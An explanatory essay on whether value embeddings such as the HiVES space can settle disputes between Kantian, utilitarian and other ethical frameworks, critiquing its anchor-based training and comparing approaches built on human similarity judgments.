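# Can learned value embeddings settle disagreements between ethical frameworks?

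## Ethical frameworks, value embeddings and what it would mean to settle a dispute

An ethical framework is a theory of what makes acts right or wrong. Philosophers usually count three main families: utilitarianism, deontology and virtue ethics. An embedding is a list of numbers that a trained model assigns to a text. The numbers serve as coordinates, so a computer can measure how close two texts are. Researchers have begun to build value embeddings, which place values, duties, rights and moral judgments from several theories in one shared value space, and to treat closeness in that space as similarity. A Kantian principle and a utilitarian one might turn out to be very close together. Whether that would show that the two theories agree on that point depends on what the theories disagree about and on what the distances measure.

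### What makes an act right, and what people value

Utilitarians base rightness on well-being. In *Utilitarianism*, Mill held that "actions are right in proportion as they tend to promote happiness". He defined happiness as pleasure and the absence of pain, and he counted everyone's happiness, not only the agent's. In this theory, rules such as "do not lie" are lessons from long experience of what acts tend to do. When two such rules conflict, the agent appeals directly to happiness. Act utilitarians apply the happiness test to each act.

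Kantian deontology is a theory of duty grounded in the worth of persons. In *Groundwork of the Metaphysics of Morals*, Kant argued that every rational being exists as an end in itself, with a worth that does not depend on what anyone wants. He concluded that we must treat humanity, in ourselves and in others, always also as an end and never only as a means. A lying promise, one of his examples, breaks this rule because the person who hears it cannot possibly agree to what the liar is doing, and so is used only as a means. The argument does not depend on any unhappiness the lie may cause.

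Virtue ethicists start from character. A virtue such as honesty is a deep-rooted disposition to notice, feel, choose and act in certain ways and for certain reasons, and they don't define it in terms of duty or good results. They differ on how to get from character to right action. Linda Zagzebski defines a wrong act as one that a person of practical wisdom would characteristically not do, while Michael Slote looks to the agent's actual motives.

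*Virtue Ethics* (2003), in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, compares utilitarianism, deontology and virtue ethics using the example of someone in need who obviously should be helped. The utilitarian's reason is that helping will maximise well-being. The deontologist's is that it follows a moral rule, such as doing as you would be done by, and the virtue ethicist's is that it would be charitable or benevolent. All three reach the same verdict (the judgment about the act) on different grounds (the reasons for that judgment). Each camp also uses concepts associated with the others. Utilitarians have written theories of virtue, Kant wrote a Doctrine of Virtue, and a virtue ethicist expects a wise person to consider the consequences. The camps differ in which concept they treat as fundamental and which ones they derive from it, so the vocabulary of a moral text is a poor guide to the theory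 behind it.

Psychologists of value study what people actually care about. Shalom Schwartz's theory of basic values lists ten, including security, tradition, self-direction, achievement and universalism, and treats them as broad goals that guide choices and that people rank differently. The ten form a circle, with compatible values next to each other and conflicting ones on opposite sides. According to Schwartz (2022), people everywhere feel conflicts between openness to change and conservation, and between self-transcendence (care for others) and self-enhancement (one's own success and power). The European Social Survey (2023) drew on the theory for its questions on human values. Moral Foundations Theory, which Jonathan Haidt, Jesse Graham and other psychologists developed, traces moral intuitions to a few innate systems, such as care/harm, fairness/cheating and authority/subversion. According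 to *Human Values in a Single Sentence* (2026), much of the early computer analysis of moral language built on Moral Foundations Theory.

Both of these theories are descriptive. If a survey found that every human being ranked tradition above universalism, it would not show whether the Kantian or the utilitarian was right. The two literatures also use the word "conflict" differently. Schwartz uses it for a tension in someone who cannot easily pursue two goals at once, whereas the conflict between a Kantian and a utilitarian is between two claims about what makes acts right, which cannot both be correct.

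A shared value space can combine psychological theories with theories of duties and rights. *VALUEFLOW* (Kim, Hyeon and colleagues, 2026) puts Schwartz's values and the moral foundations in one space with the philosopher W. D. Ross's duties, such as fidelity, and the jurist Karel Vasak's rights, such as freedom of expression. It labels the psychological theories "axiological" (about what is valuable) and the duties and rights "deontic" (about what one must do or may claim). The four theories do not include utilitarianism, Kantian ethics or virtue ethics, so a space described as unifying "value theories" may leave out major ethical frameworks.

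### Embeddings, directions and cosine similarity

An embedding usually has hundreds or thousands of numbers, and one can picture it as an arrow from the origin of a space with that many dimensions. The common measure of likeness between two arrows **a** and **b** is cosine similarity, the cosine of the angle between them:

cos(**a**, **b**) = (**a** · **b**) / (|**a**| × |**b**|)

The dot product **a** · **b** multiplies the two lists number by number and adds up the results. The length |**a**| is the square root of the sum of the squares of **a**'s numbers. A cosine of 1 means the vectors point in the same direction, 0 means they are at a right angle, which people read as "unrelated", and −1 means they point in opposite directions. The vectors' lengths don't affect the cosine. Kim and colleagues first divide every embedding by its own length, so the dot product alone gives the cosine.

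Two dimensions are enough to do the sum by hand. Take an invented space in which the first number records how far a text is about lying, and the second records its ground, positive for respect for persons and negative for welfare. Put three sentences in it:

- K, at (4, 1): "Do not deceive your friend, for that would use him merely as a means."
- U, at (4, −1): "Do not deceive your friend, for that would cost more welfare than it gains."
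- T, at (0, 2): "Do not steal, for that would use the owner merely as a means."

The dot product of K and U is (4 × 4) + (1 × −1) = 15. Each has length √(16 + 1) = √17, so their cosine is 15/17, or about 0.88, an angle of 28 degrees. The dot product of K and T is 2 and their lengths are √17 and 2, so their cosine is about 0.24. The Kantian sentence K and the utilitarian sentence U are close together because both are about lying, while the two Kantian sentences, K and T, are far apart even though they share a justification.

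A direction is an arrow along which one property is thought to vary. Projection measures how far a text lies along that direction, and is calculated as the dot product of the text's embedding with an arrow of length 1 pointing the same way. In the invented space, the direction for ground is (0, 1). K projects to 1, T to 2 and U to −1, so the two Kantian sentences now fall on one side and the utilitarian one on the other, although the points have not moved. Projection picks out one property, whereas cosine similarity mixes every property that the embedding records, weighting each by its size.

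Real spaces do not come with labelled axes, so researchers have to estimate directions, often from a model's activations. These are the numbers inside a language model while it processes a text. The model splits the text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and passes them through a stack of layers, each of which outputs a list of numbers for every token. Xu and Sun (2026), in *Steering Vectors for Competing Ethical Frameworks Are Interchangeable*, gave moral dilemmas to models with 32 layers, once with a neutral request for a decision and reasons and once with a request to apply a framework that they defined. They recorded layer 20's output for the last token each time. The average difference between the recordings is an arrow. Researchers might call it "the Kantian direction" if the framework was Kant's, but that name is a guess about what the arrow tracks, because the request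 to apply Kant's ethics differs from the neutral one both in asking for a framework at all and in asking for Kant's.

### A lie to a friend, and a lie to save one

Xu and Sun also give an example of rival frameworks, in which a Kantian and a utilitarian may both refuse to deceive a friend. The Kantian objects that deceiving people uses them merely as means, and the utilitarian objects that the lie would do more harm to welfare than good. They reach different verdicts when a life depends on the lie.

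The second half of the example has a long history. In a 1797 essay, Kant discussed a case in which a would-be killer asks a man about his friend's hiding place, and the man must answer yes or no. As Timmermann (2025) sets out in *Bidding farewell to Kant’s ‘murderer at the door’*, Kant held that the man must answer truthfully, whatever follows. Mill's principle leads to the opposite answer. Mill thought the rule against lying was sacred, because every lie weakens the trust in human assertion that social well-being depends on, but he allowed an exception when only a denial can save someone from great and undeserved evil.

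Not every Kantian agrees with Kant here. An anonymous Kantian whom Timmermann quotes, writing before Kant's essay appeared, held that one must lie to the pursuer. According to Wood (2011), in *Kant and the right to lie reviewed essay*, most Kantians who have dealt with the topic have tried to distance themselves from Kant's strictness, usually by denying that it follows from his own principles. So the Kantian who disagrees with the utilitarian here is a strict one, and Kantians' views on lying do not form a single point in an embedding space.

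Kant also changed his grounds for the duty not to lie, which Timmermann calls his "go-to duty". In the 1770s he held that lying was wrong because it broke a tacit contract for exchanging information, and he allowed some untruths. By the 1790s he considered truthfulness an absolute duty that speakers owe to themselves. In his 1797 essay, which belongs to the philosophy of law, he argued that a right to lie would undermine the possibility of contracts and so wrong humanity in general. This last argument resembles Mill's, since both concern the damage lying does to trust and to society at large. But Mill treats that damage as a harm that a large enough evil can outweigh, whereas Kant treats it as a wrong that no benefit can justify.

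### Four kinds of disagreement

Chalmers, in *Verbal Disputes*, calls a dispute verbal when it arises wholly from a disagreement about what some expression means. Suppose Sue says something false that she believes to be true. One person, using "lie" for any false statement, says that Sue lied, and another says that she did not. They may agree on everything Sue did and on how much to blame her. A dispute with Kant about lying could involve the same confusion, because his central definitions of lying leave out the intention to deceive, which many people would include.

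Some disagreements that look moral are about facts. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Disagreement* (2021) gives the example of people who disagree about the death penalty because they disagree about its effects. In the lying example, two utilitarians could disagree about whether the lie will work. The friend may have slipped away to the place the liar names, or the pursuer may disbelieve whatever he is told, in which case the truth would protect the friend better. Better information would resolve the utilitarians' disagreement but would not change a strict Kantian's mind.

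People can also share values and agree on the facts but weigh those values differently. Two of the friend's neighbours might both care about honesty and safety, and both count "that would be a lie" as a reason against speaking, but one ranks honesty higher. Schwartz's surveys measure such differences, since in his theory everyone has the same ten values but ranks them differently.

Kantians and utilitarians disagree about the grounds for moral verdicts. They can do so even when their verdicts match, as when both refuse to deceive a friend, and a list of matching verdicts will not reveal the disagreement. Chalmers considers a Kantian and a consequentialist (someone who, like the utilitarian, judges acts by their results) who agree on all the non-moral properties of an act but disagree about whether it is right. He judges their dispute to be substantive on its face. The literature on moral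 disagreement also has a stronger notion, "radical" disagreement, which would persist in the best conditions for inquiry that human beings could hope for. Some theorists look for it among philosophers, who know each other's arguments and have had time to reflect. It remains unclear how much moral disagreement is radical, partly because there is no agreed list of shortcomings in moral thinking.

An argument may involve several of these disagreements at once. Two people who disagree about lying to the pursuer may mean different things by "lie", expect different results from it and hold different theories of what is right. Agreeing on what "lie" means would not resolve the other two differences.

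### Three senses of "settle"

One way to settle a dispute is to show that the two sides never disagreed. Disputes over words are naturally settled this way, and some others can be too. For example, one society may accept polygamy while another condemns it. If each is judging the practice only for itself, under its own conditions, the judgments are compatible, and the two societies may even hold the same basic principles.

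Settling a dispute can also mean showing which side is right. Philosophers disagree about whether there is anything to be right about. Moral realists think that there are objective moral truths, while many non-cognitivists hold that moral convictions are closer to desires than to beliefs, so that a moral disagreement is a clash of attitudes. For a value space to settle a dispute in this sense, some feature of its geometry would have to be evidence of what is right. Embedding models learn from what people have written, so anyone who treats the geometry as evidence of moral truth needs a separate argument that patterns in moral writing track that truth, which distances between embeddings cannot provide.

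Third, settling a dispute can mean finding a procedure that both sides can accept while they go on disagreeing. Mill thought utilitarianism supplied one, because utility can decide between conflicting duties, whereas systems whose moral laws all claim independent authority have "no common umpire". But utility is the utilitarians' own standard, and a strict Kantian has no reason to accept it. Political philosophers who defend "public reason" set a stricter test, under which a government may use force only on principles that all citizens could reasonably accept. A procedure faces a further difficulty if the values at stake are incommensurable, meaning that they have no common unit of measurement.

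### Does a shared space clarify disagreement or hide it?

One hypothesis is that a shared value space clarifies disagreement, because it should place statements that differ only in wording close together and keep statements with different grounds apart. People could then stop arguing about differences in wording and discuss the differences in grounds. Kim and colleagues have a related hope for their own space. They say that models that ignore the hierarchy of values conflate distinct values such as fairness and equality, and they train their model to respect that hierarchy.

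The rival hypothesis is that the embedding space hides disagreement. Statements may be close in the space because they share a topic, vocabulary or tone, or because training tied them to the same reference text. A reader may then mistake this closeness for moral agreement. The invented sentences K and U, with a cosine of 0.88, show that closeness without agreement is mathematically possible.

Early evidence is mixed, sometimes within one experiment. *Internal Value Alignment in Large Language Models through Controlled Value Vector Activation (2025)* reports cosine similarities between directions for Schwartz's ten values inside a language model. Values from the same broad group had similar directions, as the first hypothesis predicts, but so did security and self-direction, which Schwartz places in the opposing groups of conservation and openness to change.

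Both hypotheses can be true of the same space, since it might handle differences in wording well and differences in justification badly. Mill's and Kant's arguments about lying and trust make a good test. A space that clarifies disputes would have to keep the two arguments apart even though they share most of their subject matter. It would also have to place Kant's argument closer to a Kantian argument against theft than to Mill's argument against lying, at least along some direction that researchers could find without knowing the answer beforehand.

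## Building one space from several theories

Whether a value space can separate Kant's argument about lying from Mill's depends largely on what its builders trained it to treat as similar. HiVES is the hierarchical value embedding space inside VALUEFLOW, which also scores how strongly a text expresses a value and steers language models toward chosen values. HiVES is a good case to examine because Kim and colleagues published their labelling rules, training objectives and most of their settings. They built it by retraining Qwen3-Embedding-0.6B, a general-purpose embedding model, in two stages. The first teaches the model the structure of each theory separately, and the second aligns the theories with one another.

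### Four theories as trees

Kim and colleagues write each theory as a tree that runs from broad categories to narrow ones. Schwartz's tree has four broad groups at the top, then twelve values (his original ten plus the later additions, humility and face), then sub-values such as caring and dependability, both part of benevolence. Moral Foundations Theory has six foundations with 26 virtues beneath them. Vasak's tree starts with three generations of human rights (first civil and political rights, then economic, social and cultural rights, then "solidarity" rights such as peace and self-determination) and goes down to particular rights, such as the right to vote. Ross's tree has a single level of seven duties: fidelity, reparation, gratitude, justice, beneficence, self-improvement and non-maleficence (not harming others).

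The tree format leaves out parts of the original theories. Schwartz arranged his values in a circle, where some sit between two groups, so the published tree has to list hedonism, humility and face twice each. The tree omits more of Ross's theory. He held that each duty binds unless a weightier one overrides it, and that people must judge which duty is weightier in each particular case. HiVES includes his list of duties but not his account of how to choose between them.

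The roughly 120,000 distinct texts come from six existing collections. About 68,000 are for the moral foundations, 22,000 for Schwartz's values, and 30,000 for duties and rights together. Many only describe an act, such as "Stealing bread to save a starving child", and give no ground on which a theory could approve or condemn it.

Utilitarianism and Kant's theory are not among the four theories, so no training label distinguished one from the other. Ross's duties of beneficence and non-maleficence concern other people's welfare, but he disagreed with both Mill and Kant in thinking that no single principle could account for all of morality. The trained model will still return an embedding for a sentence by Mill or Kant, as it will for any text.

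### Seven models vote on the labels

A panel of seven language models, including GPT-4.1, Claude 4 Sonnet and Qwen3-32B, decides where each text belongs in the tree of values. The models start at the root and vote on the branches below it. A branch wins with five of the seven votes or a lead of at least two, so three votes are enough if the other four each go to a different branch. If no branch wins, the models vote again with "Neutral" as an extra option, and the text goes no further down the tree if a majority choose it. Human annotators, who can see the models' vote counts, decide any cases that are still unresolved. The panel then moves to the winning branch and repeats the vote. A text ends up with a path through the tree, such as self-transcendence, benevolence, caring. The models also vote separately on whether the text supports or opposes its final category.

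When a text is classified from the top down, an early mistake keeps it from reaching the right leaf. *Do Schwartz Higher-Order Values Help Sentence-Level Human Value Detection?* (2026) tested a strict version of this procedure on single sentences. The procedure often lowered accuracy on the final labels because early errors compounded and the classifiers missed values they should have caught. Those experiments used small models. A panel of seven larger ones probably makes fewer errors at each step, but its early errors can still compound.

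The published algorithm sends each text down only one theory's tree, so the labels at this stage don't indicate whether a text about one of Ross's duties means the same as, or conflicts with, a text about one of Schwartz's values. The links between theories come from the anchors.

### Anchors between the theories

An anchor is a reference text to which training ties items from different theories. To make their anchors, Kim and colleagues embedded all the texts with a larger off-the-shelf model, Qwen3-Embedding-8B, and used k-means clustering to divide the embeddings into about 500 groups of near neighbours. They then gave GPT-4.1 five to ten central examples from each group and had it write one neutral sentence stating what the examples had in common, "without implying endorsement". The researchers dropped groups with fewer than five examples, merged near-duplicates and did a light review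 by hand. That left 274 anchors, including "Telling a lie to protect someone's emotions" and "Stealing food to help a hungry individual".

The first decision about which texts belong together across theories therefore came from an ordinary embedding model that nobody had yet trained on values. Such models tend to group texts by topic, and one published group shows what can happen. It contains someone who dies rescuing children from a church on fire, a player who gives up teammates for a win, and a healing spell that saves a billion people at the price of one life. GPT-4.1 summed them up as "Sacrificing someone to save others." A Kantian would want to know at once whose life it is, because giving up one's own life for others is a different matter from using someone else's as a means. The anchor removes that distinction. (Another anchor, "Sacrificing one individual to save a greater number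 of people", is more precise.)

Kim and colleagues also prepared 407 plain-language duties, values and rights, such as "Duty to obey traffic laws" and "Right to a dignified death". The second stage of training uses these as further reference points.

### The two training objectives

Both stages use contrastive training. The model embeds a batch of texts, and a formula called a loss gives a high number when texts that should be close are far apart relative to the rest. Training adjusts the model step by step to lower the loss.

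Write **z**ᵢ for the embedding of text i, divided by its own length. The similarity score of texts i and j is

sᵢⱼ = (**z**ᵢ · **z**ⱼ) / τ

The dot product is again the cosine. The Greek letter τ (tau) is the temperature, a small positive number, and dividing by it magnifies differences between cosines. (The only value that Kim and colleagues report for this loss is 0.10, in the second stage.) The loss at level v of the tree is

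Lᵥ = (1/|I|) Σ_{i∈I} (1/|Pᵥ(i)|) Σ_{j∈Pᵥ(i)} −log [ exp(sᵢⱼ) / Σ_{a≠i} exp(sᵢₐ) ]

Here I is the batch and |I| is the number of texts in it, 64 in HiVES. Pᵥ(i) is the set of "positives" for text i, meaning the other texts in the batch that share its path down to level v and its direction (supporting or opposing). |Pᵥ(i)| is the number of positives. The index j runs over the positives, while a runs over every text in the batch except i. The function exp raises e to the given power, which makes every score positive, and log is the natural logarithm. The fraction in square brackets is the share of text i's total similarity that comes from the positive j. The negative logarithm of this share is close to 0 when the share is close to 1, and it grows as the share shrinks. The model can lower the loss by moving i and j together or by moving i away from the other texts.

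The hierarchical loss averages over the V levels of the tree:

L_hier = (1/V) Σᵥ Lᵥ

Two supportive texts about caring count as a positive pair at all three levels of Schwartz's tree. A text about caring and one about dependability count as a pair at the top two levels, and a text about benevolence and one about universalism only at the top level. Averaging over the levels therefore pulls texts together most strongly when they share the most of their path. The first stage of training uses this method for 450,000 steps.

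The loss can train the model to ignore differences in grounds. Suppose the panel files K and U, the Kantian and utilitarian sentences against deceiving a friend in the invented space, as supporting Ross's duty of fidelity. They are then positives, so training pulls them together even though their grounds differ. If the panel files T, the Kantian sentence against stealing, under another duty, training pushes it away from K. The model would then learn the same arrangement that made the invented space misleading, with K near U and far from T.

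The second stage adds the anchors, using a standard contrastive loss called InfoNCE. Let **c**₁ to **c**_K be the embeddings of K anchors, each of length 1, and let **c**₊ be the one assigned to text i. Then

InfoNCE(i) = −log [ exp(**z**ᵢ · **c**₊ / τ) / Σₖ exp(**z**ᵢ · **c**ₖ / τ) ]

The sum in the denominator runs over all K anchors, including the assigned one. The formula has the same shape as before, with anchors in the place of other texts. It is small when text i is much closer to its own anchor than to any other. Kim and colleagues use two sets of anchors, "individual" and "theory-level", and average InfoNCE over the batch for each, which gives L_ind and L_theory. The temperature is 0.07 for both. The full objective, which they run for another 50,000 steps, is

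L = L_hier + λ_ind L_ind + λ_theory L_theory

The weights λ (lambda) set how much each part counts, with 0.5 for the individual anchors and 1.0 for the theory-level ones. Kim and colleagues don't make clear which set contains the 274 cross-theory anchors and which contains the plain-language duties, values and rights. The assignment affects how strongly this stage pulls the theories together, because an anchor can do so only if texts from more than one theory belong to it.

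### A duty and a value on one anchor

A toy example shows the pull at work. Take two texts and three anchors:

- F, which the panel has filed under Ross's duty of fidelity: "You promised your friend a hiding place, so you owe it to him."
- B, filed under Schwartz's value of benevolence: "I want to be someone my friends can count on."
- The anchors "Helping a friend in danger" at (1, 0), "Keeping a promise" at (0, 1) and "Spending time with friends" at (0, −1).

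F starts at (0.71, 0.71), halfway between the anchors about danger and promises. B starts at (0.71, −0.71), halfway between the anchors about danger and spending time. Both texts have "Helping a friend in danger" as their assigned anchor, but they are 90 degrees apart, so their cosine is 0.

F's cosines with the three anchors are 0.71, 0.71 and −0.71. Dividing by the temperature of 0.07 gives about 10.1, 10.1 and −10.1. After exponentiation, the third is negligible and the first two are equal, so the assigned anchor has half the total and the loss is −log(0.5), or 0.69. Training moves F toward its anchor. When F is 15 degrees away, its cosines are 0.97, 0.26 and −0.26, the assigned anchor has more than 99.99 percent of the total, and the loss is almost 0. B moves toward the same anchor from the other side and also ends 15 degrees away. The two texts are then 30 degrees apart, and their cosine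 has risen from 0 to 0.87.

The calculation never compared the promise with the friendship. It would have given the same result if F had contained the claim that nobody owes a friend anything, as long as the text had the same anchor and starting point. If two texts each have a cosine of c with one anchor, and c is not negative, their cosine with each other is at least 2c² − 1, whatever their content. For c = 0.95, that minimum is about 0.81.

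In real training, the hierarchical loss also stays active during the second stage. F and B share no path in any tree, so this loss pushes them apart whenever they appear in the same batch. Their final distance is a compromise between that push and the opposing pull.

### What the scores measure

Kim and colleagues evaluate HiVES in three ways. For ranking accuracy, they sort texts into five bins by how much of a reference text's path they share, then count how often a text from a nearer bin has a higher cosine with the reference than one from a farther bin. For similarity correlation, they give every pair of texts an affinity score, with one point for each shared level and half a point for the same direction, and correlate it with the pair's cosine. For orthogonality, they compute a vector for each value by subtracting the average embedding of the opposing texts from that of the supporting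 ones. The orthogonality of two values is 1 minus the absolute cosine between their vectors, so it is highest when the vectors are at right angles.

Kim and colleagues compared HiVES with the embedding model it started from and with UniVaR, another embedding space built for values. On Schwartz's values and the moral foundations, HiVES improved ranking accuracy by over 20% and similarity correlation by over 50%, and its value directions were closer to orthogonal. The first two scores use the same kind of labels that HiVES was trained on and the baselines were not, and the paper mentions no texts held back for testing. The gains show that a model can learn the trees, which is useful for finding texts about a given value. A model could learn a badly drawn tree just as well, so the gains don't show that the trees are accurate.

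The affinity score is also an unreliable measure of agreement. Two texts that take opposite sides on the same sub-value share three levels and score 3, while two texts that support neighbouring sub-values, such as caring and dependability, share two levels and a direction and score 2.5. An embedding that matched these scores perfectly would therefore place the opposing texts closer together than the texts that support neighbouring sub-values. The training loss counteracts this, since it counts only texts with the same direction as positives. Orthogonality also fits Schwartz's theory poorly. On his circle, neighbouring values should have similar directions and conflicting ones should point in opposite directions, but the measure penalises both.

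All three scores concern structure within a theory. For links between theories, Kim and colleagues present heat maps of cosine similarity for all six pairs of theories and call the areas of high similarity "sensible bridges". For example, the moral foundation of care/harm is close to Ross's beneficence, and authority/subversion is close to Schwartz's conformity and security. These links do look sensible, but the only check on them is the researchers' own impression. Their study with 25 human evaluators covered the intensity scores, and the light review of the anchors removed duplicates and settled borderline cases. Nobody outside the project judged whether the pairs that HiVES places close together belong together, or whether it misses other pairs that do.

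### Closeness as a training target

Closeness between theories in HiVES is weak evidence that they agree, because the training encourages closeness whether or not they do. The second stage rewards the model for moving texts toward shared anchors, regardless of what the theories imply about the situation each anchor describes. Kim and colleagues say that the first stage alone leaves the theories misaligned, and they added the second to correct this. The short distance between beneficence and care is therefore partly a result of the training objective rather than a discovery about ethics.

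The anchors only partly explain why beneficence and care are close. They don't mention either category by name, and if texts from the two categories had landed on different anchors, the categories might have stayed apart. The heat maps therefore do carry information about which situations come up in each category's texts. To find out how much of the closeness the anchors created, one could train a second model without them, or with texts assigned to anchors at random, and see which bridges remain. Kim and colleagues report neither comparison.

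A defender of HiVES can reply that the anchors were never meant to show agreement. Kim and colleagues call them "common semantic reference points" for situations, and told GPT-4.1 to avoid endorsement. On this reading, a duty and a Schwartz value with the same anchor are about the same subject. This claim is modest but useful. Someone who wants to know what several traditions have written about lying to spare a person's feelings could start from the anchor for that situation and collect texts from each tradition.

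The reply seems right about the method, but it means that closeness does not imply agreement. A Kantian and a utilitarian can argue about a white lie because they share a subject. Describing the subject is not always neutral either. Whether the burning church and the healing spell are one situation or two is a moral question, and GPT-4.1's summary depended on an answer to it. If the clusters had separated one's own sacrifice from other people's, HiVES would have learned different neighbours.

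### Which distinctions the labels supply

An earlier experiment gives some idea of what happens without labels. Park, Liscio and Murukannaiah (2024), in *Morality is Non-Binary*, embedded about 35,000 tweets that annotators had labelled with ten categories, a virtue and a vice for each of the five moral foundations. They compared an off-the-shelf embedding model with two retrained versions. The unsupervised version learned only to match a sentence with a slightly altered copy of itself. The supervised version learned from triples of tweets, moving one tweet closer to another with the same labels and further from a third with opposing or unrelated labels.

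To test the result on outside material, Park and colleagues embedded the words of a moral dictionary that the tweet annotators had not helped create and sorted them into ten clusters. They measured purity, the share of words that carry the most common label in their cluster. It was 0.71 for the supervised model, 0.56 for the off-the-shelf one and 0.45 for the unsupervised one. The off-the-shelf embeddings grouped best into two clusters, which Park and colleagues link to earlier findings of a simple divide between dos and don'ts. Only supervised training separated the foundations. These models are older, and current ones may learn more without labels. Still, if even the familiar difference between fairness and loyalty needed labels, it would be risky to assume that embeddings will capture a difference in grounds without them, and HiVES has no labels for grounds.

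In the 2024 space, care and purity were unexpectedly similar, as were betrayal and subversion, and neither the labels nor the theory accounted for this. Park and colleagues found "god" throughout the care and purity tweets, especially those about relief after Hurricane Sandy, and "Obama" and "protest" in the betrayal and subversion tweets. In the dictionary words, the average cosine of care and purity fell from 0.50 to 0.39, while that of betrayal and subversion stayed at 0.51. Much of the similarity between care and purity therefore seems to come from what people were tweeting about. The similarity between betrayal and subversion might reflect a real relationship between the two vices, or an association the model learned in training. No one has run a comparable check on the cross-theory links in HiVES.

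Researchers can also include the missing theories in the labels. For *Beyond Binary Moral Judgment*, Aijaz, Goel and colleagues (2026) collected 450 moral cases, thirty for each of fifteen sub-theories that include act utilitarianism, Kantian deontology and Aristotelian virtue ethics. The language model DeepSeek V3 scored each case for consequentialism, virtue ethics and deontology, with the three scores adding up to 1. Each case is therefore a point in a triangle with one of these three theories at each corner. A classifier that used these scores, text embeddings and facts about the context identified the right sub-theory for 88.9% of cases. With embeddings alone, it was right for 77.8%, compared with less than 7% for random guessing.

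This suggests that grounds do leave a trace in text, at least when researchers choose the texts to illustrate them. But when Aijaz and colleagues could not find enough cases for a sub-theory, they had DeepSeek write more from a prompt that explained it, and those cases may contain telltale vocabulary. They also treated DeepSeek's scores as the true values because it agreed with human annotators. While HiVES can build in agreement between theories through shared anchors, the triangle builds in rivalry because its scores add up to 1, so a case can become more deontological only by becoming less of something else. An act that Kant and Mill would both firmly condemn can therefore land midway between their corners, and so can an act about which neither has much to say.

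### One theory as the scaffold

A simpler way to get several theories into one space is to use one of them to define the dimensions. In *Do LLMs Have Values?*, Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026) placed about 95,000 people's answers to the World Values Survey and the responses of 106 language models in a space whose ten dimensions are Schwartz's values. Everything in such a space can be compared without anchors, but two respondents with the same ten scores occupy the same point, however different their reasons.

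Zheng, Ren and colleagues (2026) did something similar with 140 moral statements in *Beyond Value Benchmarks*. They used Schwartz's refined list of 19 values as the "primary coordinate system" and gave each statement exactly one main label from it. A statement could also have several tags from Moral Foundations Theory and Morality-as-Cooperation, but these did not affect its place in the scheme. Morality-as-Cooperation explains morality as a set of solutions to problems of cooperation.

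The 140 statements are spread unevenly across the values. Universalism-concern, which covers justice and the welfare of all people, has 42, while stimulation, humility and power over resources have none. One statement under universalism-concern says that people are irreplaceable individuals and not "disposable tools", however efficient it might seem to treat them that way, which is close to Kant's principle of humanity. Another says that we have a responsibility to care about suffering in other countries, which a utilitarian would readily accept. Both statements are labeled universalism-concern in one theory, care and fairness in another, and fairness in the third, so adding two more theories to the scaffold did not separate them.

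However, Zheng and colleagues used these labels to choose and group the statements, not to train an embedding. Their distances come from 35 people who each sorted all 140 statements by how much priority each deserved. The labels could therefore limit which disagreements could appear, but they could not reduce the distance between the two statements. If participants gave one a high priority and the other a low one, the distance could reflect that.

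## Building a moral space from human judgments of similarity

Zheng and colleagues had people sort statements by priority. A more direct way to build a moral space is to ask people how morally similar two situations are, then place the situations so that the distances between them match the answers. This method needs no embedding model or anchors. Because closeness in this space comes from people's moral judgments, it ought to be a better guide to moral similarity than closeness between texts.

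### Principles as regions

The geometry comes from the theory of conceptual spaces, in which the philosopher Peter Gärdenfors treats a concept as a region in a space of similarities. Colour is the standard example. People find light blue and ice blue more alike than ice blue and mahogany red, and distances in a space with three dimensions (hue, lightness and chroma, or strength of colour) can reproduce such judgments. "Blue" is a region of that space. A child learning a concept only has to remember a few typical examples, or prototypes, and group each new thing with the prototype it most resembles. A penguin goes with the birds because it is more like a crow than a typical fish. According to *Cheaper Spaces*, part of the theory's appeal is that a detailed space gives researchers predictions to test, such as how fully a borderline item belongs to a concept.

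Martin Peterson applied the theory to the ethics of technology. Peterson (2017), in *Moralens geometri* ("The Geometry of Morality"), and in a longer book of the same year, *The Ethics of Technology*, treats each moral choice as a point, with similar choices close together. His starting point is Aristotle's rule that we should treat like cases alike. He proposes five principles, each of which sets a condition that a use of technology must meet to be right:

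- Cost-benefit: it produces a larger surplus of benefits over costs than any alternative.
- Precaution: people take reasonable measures against threats that are uncertain but not negligible.
- Sustainability: it causes no significant long-term depletion of natural, social or economic resources.
- Autonomy: it does not reduce the independence, self-governance or freedom of the people affected.
- Fairness: it does not lead to unfair inequalities among them.

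Each principle has at least one paradigm case, where it is clear what to do and which principle explains why. Internet censorship in China is a paradigm case for autonomy, and deciding which safety improvements to cars should come first is one for cost-benefit. Any other case falls under the principle with the nearest paradigm case. If **p**₁ to **p**₅ are the paradigm cases, the region of principle k is

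Vₖ = { **x** : |**x** − **p**ₖ| ≤ |**x** − **p**ⱼ| for every j }

Mathematicians call this way of dividing a space a Voronoi tessellation. The border between two neighbouring regions runs halfway between their paradigm cases.

Peterson gives two ways of finding a paradigm case. One is to choose in advance a case that almost everyone agrees about. In a survey of 583 of his students, 89.5 percent applied the precautionary principle to the 1986 launch of the space shuttle *Challenger*, which went ahead despite an engineer's warning about leaks. The other is to average the positions of all the cases to which most people apply a principle. When Peterson did this, the principle most students chose matched the region each case fell in for all but two cases. Some of that match is automatic, since the average position of a group of cases tends to be near them. A separate survey of 240 philosophers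 provides better evidence, since their similarity judgments were almost the same as the students'.

In 2018 Peterson argued that his geometry could also help to align AI systems with human values. Designers often approach this task by looking for a utility function, which gives every outcome a number for how good it is. A system built on Peterson's regions would instead compare a new situation with the paradigm cases and apply the nearest principle, so designers would not have to specify a utility function beforehand. This is an advantage for theories that ordinary numbers cannot represent, such as one that ranks some options as infinitely better than others. But designers would still need numbers to measure similarity and weight each dimension, and someone to rate each new case. Peterson's book suggests eventually leaving the comparisons to machines, and language models can produce ratings.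 *Levels of Analysis for Large Language Models* (2025) describes maps of colours and consonants, made from GPT-4's similarity ratings, that reproduce patterns found in people. The same may not hold for moral cases, where people differ more.

### From ratings to distances

Multidimensional scaling, which psychologists have used since the 1960s, turns similarity ratings into a map. *Getting aligned on representational alignment* (2023) describes its aim as a space with few dimensions in which more similar items are closer together. Peterson compares it to measuring the distances between ten cities along the curved surface of the earth and then drawing a flat map from them. Some distances on the map will be slightly wrong, and the technique is meant to keep these errors as small as possible. An exact arrangement of ten cases may take up to nine dimensions, but Peterson uses two or three so that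 people can look at the result.

Let sᵢⱼ be the average rated similarity of cases i and j, and dᵢⱼ their distance on the map. A function f converts similarity into a target distance. In "interval" scaling f is a straight line, so equal steps in similarity become equal steps in distance. The usual measure of error is

stress-1 = √[ Σ (f(sᵢⱼ) − dᵢⱼ)² / Σ dᵢⱼ² ]

Both sums run over all pairs of cases. A perfect map has a stress of 0.

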